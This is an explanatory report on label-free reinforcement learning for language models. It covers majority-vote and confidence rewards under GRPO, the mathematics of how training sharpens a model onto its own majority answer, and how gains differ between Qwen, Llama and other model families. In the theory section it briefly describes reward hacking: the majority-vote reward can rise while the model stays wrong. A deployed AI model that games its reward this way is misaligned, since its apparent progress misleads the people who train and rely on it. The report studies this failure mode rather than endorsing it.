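# Why label-free reinforcement learning helps some language models and not others: the role of initial accuracy and model family

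## How a model is trained on its own majority answer

Label-free reinforcement learning methods train a language model without giving it any correct answers. The model attempts problems, a program computes a reward for each attempt from the model's own outputs, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The most common version uses a vote. The program collects many attempts at one problem and rewards those that reached the most frequent final answer. In 2025 several groups reported large gains from such training, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen models. Other groups then found smaller gains or none on other models, and researchers still disagree about why.

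### Rewards from checkable answers

Training a model on its own majority answer modifies an older method that uses known correct answers. Many mathematics problems have a single short answer, so a program can compare the final answer in a response with the correct one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is called the gold reward. The model writes its own reasoning and final answer, and learns only from this reward, without worked solutions.

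Most of the experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developer DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics models. For each problem the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO compares every response with the average of its own group. The *advantage* of response *j* to problem *i* is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i}{s_i}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the response's reward, $\bar{r}_i$ is the mean reward of the group, and $s_i$ is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1. The update then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Many implementations add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

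A response's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the other responses in its group. If all the responses to a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this reliance on comparison as the reason GRPO often runs with far more samples per problem than older algorithms.

### The majority-vote reward, step by step

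Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, put the model's most frequent answer in the place of the correct one and left the rest of the procedure alone. One step of training on one problem goes like this:

1. The model writes a number of responses, with enough randomness that they differ. Zuo and colleagues drew 64.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The program counts the answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
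4. Each response whose answer equals the label gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the model. To save computation, Zuo and colleagues used only 32 of the 64 responses in this last step.

The "majority" answer here is the most frequent one, whatever its share of the votes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that this differs from a strict majority, which needs more than half. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) broke ties in favour of the shortest answer in *SeRL*, where the model also wrote its own practice problems.

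Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem. Five end in 12, two end in 15 and one ends in 9. The label is 12, so five responses get 1 and three get 0, and the mean reward is 0.625. Before normalisation, each response ending in 12 has an advantage of +0.375, and each of the other three has −0.625. (Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.484, turns these into +0.77 and −1.29.)

If 12 is the correct answer, the gold reward gives the same numbers, so the missing answer key makes no difference. If 15 is correct, the gold reward has a mean of 0.25, with advantages of +0.75 for the two responses ending in 15 and −0.25 for the other six. The majority vote instead gives the two correct responses −0.625 each, the same as the response ending in 9, so it pushes all three down and pushes the five wrong responses ending in 12 up. If the correct answer is 20, which no response found, the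 gold reward is zero for the whole group and produces no update, but the majority vote still pushes the model towards 12.

The two rewards can therefore produce different updates only through problems whose majority answer is wrong, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) sets out formally. But each training step combines many problems. Wilson and colleagues used 256 per step with 16 responses each, and GRPO sums all their contributions into one change to the same parameters. The numbers above are one problem's contribution, so what happens to the two correct responses also depends on the other 255 problems.

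The vote is also only an estimate of the model's most common answer, and eight new samples from the same model might put 15 ahead of 12. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The sampled winner may differ from the answer the model would give most often in the long run, and that long-run favourite may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples fixes only the first error, which matters much more on some problems than on others. When they drew 32 samples per problem from a small Qwen model, the samples agreed almost unanimously on some problems, but on others the answers were so scattered that a second draw could easily change the winner.

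### Measuring the result

Later results turn on five metrics, and all of them can be computed from the same eight samples.

*pass@1* is the accuracy of a single response, estimated as the share of responses that are correct. Its average over a set of problems before training is the model's *initial accuracy*. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct, and *maj@k* is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among *k* responses. *Label accuracy* is maj@k on the training problems, or the share of them whose majority answer is correct. Its value before training is the model's *prior accuracy*. *Reward accuracy* is the share of individual responses whose reward from the vote matches the gold reward.

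| Metric for the eight samples | 12 is correct | 15 is correct | 20 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| pass@2 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0 |
| pass@8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| maj@8, and label accuracy on this problem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

In the middle column, the model solves the problem in two of eight attempts, but the label is wrong. Initial accuracy and prior accuracy can also differ like this across a whole benchmark. A model that is right 30% of the time on every problem may have high label accuracy if its wrong answers to each problem vary, or zero label accuracy if they are all the same.

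The last column shows that a reward can be correct even when the label is wrong. Three of the eight responses correctly get 0 because their wrong answers differ from the majority answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it a large part of why their method works on hard problems. On one problem set, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, but reward accuracy was 92% because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up just 16.6% of the total. However, a rule that gave 0 to every response would also have a high reward accuracy on problems the model mostly gets wrong, and it would teach the model nothing. Reward accuracy can be high even if, as in the table, every *rewarded* response is wrong.

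### Rewards from confidence

A second class of label-free methods needs no vote. It rewards a response according to how sure the model was while writing it, as measured by the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Zhao and colleagues used a quantity called self-certainty:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

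Here *o* is a response of |*o*| tokens to the question *q*, *p* is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and *U* is the uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when *p* is uniform and grows as *p* concentrates on a few tokens. The formula averages this divergence over the response, and GRPO uses the result in place of the gold reward.

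Other confidence rewards use low entropy or the probability of the whole response. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists five such formulas alongside the voting methods. Unlike voting, a confidence reward applies to the whole text and needs no extractable answer. Two responses that both end in 12 can get different rewards, and a fluent response ending in 15 can get a higher reward than a hesitant one ending in 12.

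### When the labels are set, and on which problems

Experiments that share the majority-vote reward can still differ in two ways that affect their results.

One is the timing of the vote. With *online* labels, the program repeats the vote with the current model throughout training. With *offline* labels, it takes the vote once, from the untrained model, and keeps the result. In the earlier example of eight samples, the majority answer is 12 but the correct answer is 15. If training on other problems makes 15 more common than 12, an online label switches to 15 and the reward starts to favour the correct responses, while an offline label stays at 12. Zuo and colleagues count online labels among the main reasons for their success, since a better model then produces better labels. This feedback can also make the model and its labels worse until the model collapses. In one run in *Don't Peek at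 the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model came to answer "1" to almost everything, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

The other difference is the choice of training problems. In "test-time" training, Zuo and colleagues trained on the test problems themselves, without their answers, and then measured accuracy on those same problems. This is fair if the aim is to do well on a particular set of questions, but a gain may partly reflect adaptation to those questions. The sets are also small, so the model sees each problem many times. Zuo and colleagues ran 80 episodes on their smallest set and 10 on their largest. Zhao and colleagues instead trained on a large separate set, 7,500 training problems from the MATH collection, and tested on other problems. He and colleagues ran both kinds of training on one model, using 40 problems for test-time training and about 17,000 for training on a separate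 set.

### The problem sets and the models

Three benchmarks recur, all from competition mathematics. MATH-500 has 500 problems in five levels of difficulty, with 134 at the top level, and Fang and colleagues describe it as medium-difficult. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions and are harder for most of these models. Wang and colleagues used a set of 83 AMC problems, while He and colleagues used a set of 40. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the hardest of the three. One year's set has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Zuo and colleagues measured pass@1 before any label-free training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.7% on MATH-500, 35.6% on AMC and 12.9% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48.6%, 23.3% and 4.6%.

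DAPO-17k and DeepScaleR are large training sets that also consist of competition problems, and their difficulty is mixed. Among the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-17k, He et al. found some on which more than 40% of a small Qwen model's samples agreed on the same wrong answer. Wilson et al. drew a first batch of 256 problems from DeepScaleR, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave both right and wrong responses to 164 of them.

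A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their design and pretraining data. Pretraining data is the text from which a model first learns to predict the next token. Besides Qwen, the families that matter most are Llama, from Meta, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data with its models. Qwen2.5-Math is a branch of Qwen with extra pretraining on mathematics. A *base model* has only been pretrained, while an *instruct model* has also been trained to follow instructions.

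Nearly all the evidence comes from small open-weight models, with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. Wilson and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Fang and colleagues used models with 3 and 7 billion, and Zuo and colleagues went up to 32 billion. It is an open question how far the conclusions extend to much larger models.

### Two claims to test

One claim is that label-free training helps only where the majority answer is usually right. A vote returns the answer the model produces most often, so training on it can only concentrate probability on answers the model already favoured, an effect known as *sharpening*. He and colleagues frame the claim in terms of confidence, saying that training succeeds when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails when it doesn't. Wilson and colleagues reject this account. They argue that wrong labels do little damage,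 however many there are, unless the resulting errors in the update point in a common direction across problems.

The other claim is that gains on Qwen models do not carry over to other families. He and colleagues found that Qwen models stay stable for longer than Llama models, which gives the claim some support, but Zuo and colleagues reported gains on Llama too.

The difference between model families may only reflect initial accuracy, if Qwen models start with more correct majorities on the usual benchmarks. But if a Qwen model and a Llama model with the same initial accuracy respond differently to the same training, something besides the share of correct majorities explains the difference. It could be the structure of the errors, something Qwen models acquired in pretraining, or a fault in how the gains were measured.

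## Theory: what happens to one problem when the majority is right or wrong

The claim that label-free training helps only where the majority answer is usually right has a mathematical basis, which is easiest to see for a single problem. If a model answers the same problem many times, each answer gets a share of the responses. The theory predicts which answer wins the majority vote and how training on that vote changes the shares.

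### When a vote beats a single response

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and each response is correct with probability *p*. If the model writes an odd number *n* of responses, the majority answer is correct with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *i* of the *n* responses are correct, and the sum runs over every outcome in which more than half are correct.

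| Chance that one response is correct | Majority of 9 is correct | Majority of 101 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |

Majority voting moves accuracy further from 0.5, and using more responses strengthens the effect. Condorcet proved this for juries in 1785, assuming that jurors make their mistakes independently. Real jurors rarely do, but the responses that a fixed model samples for one problem are independent. If the model has a misconception about the problem, its responses are still independent, but *p* is low.

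Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, use this calculation to explain why the majority-vote reward works for models that take images as well as text. Their example has *p* = 0.7 and ten responses, and they give the majority a 0.849 chance of being correct. That is right if a 5–5 tie counts as a failure. However, the sum they print starts at five correct responses, so it counts ties as successes and comes to 0.95. (Settling ties with a coin toss gives 0.90, the same as for nine responses.)

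Even when problems have only two possible answers, a model's initial accuracy doesn't determine its label accuracy, because *p* differs from problem to problem. A model with *p* = 0.7 on every problem has an initial accuracy of 70%, and a majority vote of nine samples gives it a label accuracy of 90%. A model that is always right on 70% of the problems and always wrong on the rest has the same initial accuracy, but its label accuracy stays at 70% however many samples vote.

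When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. He and colleagues point out that as the number of responses grows, each answer's frequency approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and 70 different wrong answers have 1% each. Among 64 responses, the correct answer gets about 19 votes and a typical wrong answer gets one or none, so the label is almost certainly correct. Now suppose the correct answer still has 30%, but one wrong answer has 40% and the other wrong answers share the remaining 30%. With enough responses, the vote settles on the wrong answer, even though the model is right as often as before.

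The majority vote in a small sample can still be right on this second problem by luck. The correct answer gets more votes than the 40% answer in about 29% of draws of eight responses and about 15% of draws of 64.

### How training sharpens the distribution

He and colleagues derive what happens when a model trains on such votes repeatedly. They start from a standard objective for reinforcement learning, which trades reward against the distance the model moves:

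$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here *r* is the majority-vote reward, π is the new model, π_old is the model before the step, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_old.

Let *p* be the majority answer's share before the step and *q* its share afterwards. Shifting probability between two responses with the same reward would cost something and gain nothing, so the best new model keeps their relative probabilities and changes only *q*. The objective then reduces to

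$$q - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An idealised step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. The next step starts from the updated model and multiplies the odds again. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes enough progress, its share converges to 1. The wording of the model's responses can still vary, because the responses that end in that answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

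The two 30% cases above show how much the outcome depends on the wrong answers. With β = 1, each step multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Idealised step | Correct answer's share, wrong answers scattered | Wrong majority's share, when it starts at 0.40 | Correct answer's share against that majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
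| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The gold reward would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.54, and then higher, in both cases. The majority-vote reward does the same when the wrong answers are scattered, but it pushes that probability close to zero when one wrong answer is the most common answer.

Across a set of problems, this means that the trained model always solves the problems whose majority answer was right at the start and never solves the others. Its final pass@1 therefore equals its prior accuracy, the label accuracy before training. Its pass@k is the same for every *k*, because it gives the same answer on every attempt. So on this theory, label-free training makes a single response as accurate as the original model's majority vote, but no more accurate.

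To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answers started with only 7% to 15% of the responses and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The majority answer never changed during training, so an answer with a small initial lead can come to make up nearly all the responses.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state a matching result, called "Model Collapse", in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. If a model trains on the majority-vote reward by gradient ascent, the probability of its most probable answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the reward rises without the model getting better at the task, which is known as reward hacking. The proposition does not require a minimum number of responses, but with few responses the most probable answer may not win the vote.

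Their analysis follows the gradient continuously through time instead of solving for the best model at each step. It uses a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for every possible output. Applied to the majority vote, one of their lemmas gives the speed at which the majority's share *p* grows:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\Big[(1-p)^2 + \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big]$$

where the $\pi_j$ are the shares of the other answers. The right-hand side is always positive, so the majority always gains. The same lemma also gives the losses of the other answers. When a wrong majority at 0.40 faces a correct answer at 0.30, nearly three quarters of its gain at first comes from the correct answer. The scattered wrong answers also have 0.30 between them, but they supply only about a quarter. In the calculation of He and colleagues, the correct answer and the scattered ones lose equally. The two models agree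 on where training ends but not on how quickly the correct answer disappears.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes. Offline labels satisfy this automatically, but online labels may not. He and colleagues used 1,024 responses per vote in their check but eight in their ordinary training runs. With eight responses, if the wrong answer has a share of 0.40 and the correct answer 0.30, more than a quarter of the votes favour the correct answer, and a run of such votes could put it ahead permanently. He and colleagues argue that the leading answer stays ahead because its share keeps rising. But its share keeps rising only if the votes keep favouring it, and they may not when two answers have similar shares.

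The other assumption is that every update raises the majority's share. This isn't enough, because a share can rise forever without passing 0.5. The proof relies on a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal step. GRPO makes this hard to satisfy as the share approaches 1. Once an answer has a 97% share, about 78% of groups of eight responses are unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no update. The equation from Zhang and colleagues also slows down too much to satisfy the condition, though it still leads to a share of 1. The prediction that the share approaches 1 is therefore better supported than the prediction of how fast it does so.

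In the derivation, β penalises distance from the latest model, but many implementations penalise distance from the model before any training. With β = 1, that version of the penalty would stop the wrong majority answer's probability at 0.64. At realistic settings the limit would hardly matter. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01, which multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$ at the optimum, and He and colleagues used no such penalty in their ordinary runs. In practice the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the model moves, so the table above shows the direction of training but not its speed.

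He and colleagues also claim that all rewards a model derives from its own outputs, including confidence rewards, lead to sharpening. Their full proof covers only the majority vote. For most of the confidence rewards they sketch a proof, which relies on more probable responses always getting higher rewards. This is true if the reward is the probability of the whole response, but not if it is an average over tokens. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets a higher average than one of 10 tokens at 0.8 each, although the longer response is far less probable as a whole (about 0.00003 against 0.11). They leave self-certainty out of the sketch because it lacks this property too, and argue only informally that it favours concentrated distributions.

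Confidence rewards also favour probable texts, and the most probable text may not contain the most probable answer. A model might reach the correct answer through hundreds of derivations, each improbable, and reach a wrong answer through one stock phrasing. Majority voting would then pick the correct answer, while the confidence reward would favour the wrong one.

### Lucky hits

The results of Zuo and colleagues on hard problems seem to contradict this picture, and they explain them with the "lucky hits" described earlier, the scattered wrong answers that correctly get 0 even under a wrong label. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and has a share *m*, and the correct answer has a share *c*. The vote rewards the first group by mistake and fails to reward the second, so

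$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - m - c$$

On AIME 2024, 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct. All the reward errors came from the 63% of problems with wrong labels, so only about 13% of the responses to those problems got the wrong reward. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can even get more accurate rewards, because its wrong answers are more frequent and more varied. They add that each label yields many rewards, so a useful signal is more likely to survive when the label is wrong.

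High reward accuracy doesn't save the problem itself, though. The correct responses get the same 0 as the scattered wrong ones, so the update still favours the wrong majority. (In an appendix, He and colleagues give a correct minority response that receives 0 as an example of a lucky hit. By their own formula it is an error, since the gold reward would be 1.)

Suppose the majority answer is wrong and makes up 10% of the responses, the correct answer makes up 3%, and the rest are scattered wrong answers. With β = 1, four idealised steps raise the majority answer's share to 86% and lower the correct answer's to 0.5%. Reward accuracy on the problem drops from 87% to 14%, because the scattered wrong answers, which correctly receive no reward, become less common.

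If this process ran to its end on every problem, reward accuracy over the whole set would fall to the level of label accuracy. That did not happen in the AIME 2024 run that Zuo and colleagues report, where label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% during training but reward accuracy stayed above 75%. On the problems with wrong labels, then, roughly half the rewards or more were still correct on average. Either training stopped long before the model settled on the wrong answers, or something else prevented it from doing so.

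Scattered answers do make the push in the wrong direction smaller. The average size of the advantages in a group, before normalisation, is 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.18 when the majority answer has a 10% share and 0.50 when it has half the responses. By this measure, a problem where the model is mostly guessing counts for less in a batch than one where half its responses agree. So lucky hits may limit the damage from a wrong label, but they can't make the label useful.

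Multiple-choice questions leave less room for lucky hits. With four options and a wrong majority, only the other two wrong options can produce them, and neither can have more votes than the majority. Those two can therefore hold at most two thirds of the responses, and only if the model never picks the correct option and divides its votes evenly among the other three. If the wrong majority gets 35% of the responses, the correct option 25% and the other two 20% each, reward accuracy is 40%. With only two options, a wrong label reverses every reward. A problem with a free numerical answer has no such limit on lucky hits, since the wrong answers can scatter over any number of values.

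The results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, fit this argument. Zuo and colleagues trained six models on it, and their accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. The same six gained between 5.4 and 27.3 points on AIME 2024. However, five of the six started between 25% and 33% on GPQA, where random guessing gives 25%. Their starting accuracy may have been too low for any vote to help, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the answer format.

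### Problems that share parameters

Training must have changed the majority answer from wrong to correct on some problems, because Zuo and colleagues report models that became more accurate than their original majority vote. That would be impossible if the majority answers never changed. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC problems, its single responses were over 20 points more accurate than the majority of 16 responses had been at the start. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they repeated the comparison with 64 responses per problem, and the trained model's single responses beat the original vote on every benchmark tested. The small samples make the original vote somewhat noisy, but hardly enough to explain a 20-point gap.

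Training can also go worse than the theorem predicts. In theory, a model settles on its initial majority answer to each problem, but the small Qwen model mentioned earlier started answering "1" to almost everything. He and colleagues produced another failure when they tested their formula with a fixed reward. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, took the majority answers as labels, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. The set-up was deliberately extreme, and reusing old responses for so many updates may have done more harm than the wrong labels. Still, the formula describes one problem at a time, so it could not have predicted how training would affect accuracy on the benchmarks.

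The simplified model of Zhang and colleagues rules out such effects because it gives each output to each problem a separate score. In a real language model, the problems share parameters, so updates from the rest of the batch could move a correct answer with a 30% share ahead of a wrong one with 40%. With online labels, the same formula would then multiply the correct answer's odds at every step.

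## The same reward on different model families

Under the theory of sharpening, two models that gave the same answers in the same proportions would settle on the same answers under the majority-vote reward, regardless of their family. To test whether family matters in practice, researchers have trained many models with the same rewards. Qwen models gained the most in nearly every comparison, but several Llama and Mistral models also gained. Part of the remaining gap may come from how each research group chose, prompted and scored its models.

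### Five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with five different rewards and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They used GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, with 16 responses per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Two of the five were the gold reward and the majority-vote reward, with offline labels from 64 responses per problem. The other three served as controls:

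- The format reward gave 1 to any response that put something inside the LaTeX command for a boxed answer, right or wrong.
- The random reward gave 1 to each response with a probability of one half, whatever it contained.
- The incorrect reward used only problems whose majority answer was wrong, and gave 1 to responses that matched the wrong answer.

If the controls raise accuracy as well, a gain from majority voting need not mean that the votes carried useful information.

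Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and every reward improved it. The reported gains differ between versions of the work. Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, published a first set on 27 May 2025 in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote another set from a different version of the abstract. The table lists both sets next to the gains in the paper of 12 June 2025, in percentage points on MATH-500.

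| Reward | Interconnects, May 2025 | Version quoted by Chandak and colleagues | Shao and colleagues, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | +24.6 | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +23.2 | +26.5 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | +21.2 | +24.6 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 | +21.4 |
| Format | +19.8 | +16.4 | +13.8 |

Longer training probably explains part of the change. An early figure caption quoted in Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives 150 training steps, while the June paper gives 300. At step 150 in the June paper, the gain was 15.6 points with the random reward and 22.0 with the format reward. The format reward's gain was therefore six points larger halfway through the run, but almost eight points smaller at the end. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 29.1 points with the gold reward and 21.4 with the random reward. From here on, this report uses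 the June 2025 values.

The model gained 24.1 points on the test problems when trained with the incorrect reward, even though every label was wrong. This was only three points less than it gained with majority labels on the full training set, so most of the gain from majority voting on this model could have come without any correct labels. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that majority voting works because the majority is usually right. It is also unexpected under the one-problem theory, in which rewarding a wrong majority answer drives out the correct one.

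Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding incorrect answers can help a model. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. And a response can only match a label if the program can extract its final answer, so the incorrect reward partly acts as a format reward.

The choice of reward mattered more on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the gold reward raised accuracy by 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data, the gold reward was clearly ahead, and the other four rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B followed the same pattern as the 7B model on MATH-500, but the random reward took over 100 steps to have an effect and raised AMC accuracy by only 4.9 points.

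### Eight other models

The other eight models were two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models (two base and two instruct) and two OLMo models, one fine-tuned on instructions. The results split roughly by family. Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500, and all five rewards raised its score, by 16.4 to 34.4 points. OLMo-2-7B rose from 9.0% to 24.5% with the gold reward, but none of the other rewards helped it noticeably.

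Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls in between. It started at 36.8%, and two of the training signals raised its score, by 7.4 and 7.2 points. These were most likely the gold and majority-vote rewards, since Shao and colleagues name those two as the kind of signal that helped this model on AIME. The other signals had little effect or lowered its score, by as much as 11.5 points. Shao and colleagues label this model's results "gains from informative signals".

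Saying that nothing works on Llama is therefore an overstatement. The often-quoted sentence in the abstract, that rewards which work for Qwen often fail on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, is about *spurious* rewards, which don't include majority voting. Lambert likewise suggests in Interconnects that majority voting may be a valid method for models such as Llama, depending on how reliable the underlying model is.

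The fairest way to judge majority voting on each model is to compare its gain with the gain from the gold reward, which uses the answer key. By that standard, majority voting did well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it helped about as much as the gold reward, although neither had much effect in this set-up. It failed more clearly on OLMo-2-7B, where the gold reward improved the model by 15.5 points and majority voting produced none of that gain.

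Initial accuracy could explain the OLMo result. A model that solves 9% of the test problems probably produces few correct majority answers on the training problems. But Qwen2.5-1.5B started even lower, at 3.0%, and still improved clearly with the incorrect reward and every other reward except the random one.

However, a score of 3.0% may be a poor measure of what Qwen2.5-1.5B can do. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, its score rose to 13.0% without any training. The same sentence lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 9.0% to 7.8%. Two models can score similarly low for different reasons, and a model that mostly fails to present its answers properly has more to gain from almost any reward than one that can't find correct answers.

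Not all Qwen models improved, either. Shao and colleagues also trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and nearly all the rewards barely improved them. Two of the three were the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did not improve even with the gold reward. Shao and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had already produced the available gains.

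### Random rewards outside Qwen

A random reward carries no information about any answer, and the advantages it produces average to zero. If it improves a model, the cause must lie in the model or the training algorithm. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues emphasize *clipping*, a part of GRPO. Once an update has moved a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the response, clipping blocks further pushes in that direction.

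The clipping limit in these experiments was 20% of a token's original probability. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops its rise. Shao and colleagues argue that training on random rewards therefore favours what the model already does most. When they switched clipping off, the random reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on average, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

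*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping causes the gains. It treats clipping's main effect under random rewards as a change in entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random rewards with equal clipping limits in both directions lowered the entropy of small instruct models from the Llama and OLMo families as well as Qwen.

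The same training concentrates the output of all three families, but accuracy rises only if a model concentrates on something useful. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in code, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to leaked test problems.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the random reward produced a gain of 21.4 points and majority voting a gain of 27.1, so much of the majority-voting gain may have come from concentration alone. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, majority voting apparently helped and the random reward didn't. The Llama gain is only a quarter as large, but it is better evidence that the model learned something from the votes themselves.

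### Test-time training on twelve models

Zuo and colleagues report much larger gains outside Qwen. They extended their experiments to more model families after Shao and colleagues pointed out the need. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's test problems, with online labels. The last column below shows the MATH-500 gain divided by the model's initial error rate, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points.

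| Model | AMC, before → after | MATH-500, before → after | MATH-500 gain | Share of MATH-500 errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | +40.3 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | +36.7 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | +20.0 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | +27.4 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | +7.0 | 40% |
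| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | +15.1 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | +17.7 | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Oat-Zero | 15.1 → 25.3 | 41.9 → 55.7 | +13.8 | 24% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | +10.2 | 17% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | +5.4 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 | +10.1 | 18% |
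| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | +1.3 | 13% |

All twelve models improved on both benchmarks, so majority voting can work outside the Qwen family. But the gains differed greatly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started within two points of each other on MATH-500, and the Qwen model gained more than twice as much. Higher initial accuracy didn't bring larger gains among the other models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the lowest starting score and the largest gain, while Ministral-8B-Instruct started almost 20 points higher and gained only 5.4 points.

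On MATH-500, training removed at least 40% of each Qwen model's errors and no more than 32% of any other model's. This division by family is also close to a division between base and instruct models. Four of the five Qwen models are base models, while all seven non-Qwen models had further training after pretraining. Qwen3-8B, the only Qwen model in the table with such training, comes closest to the Llama models.

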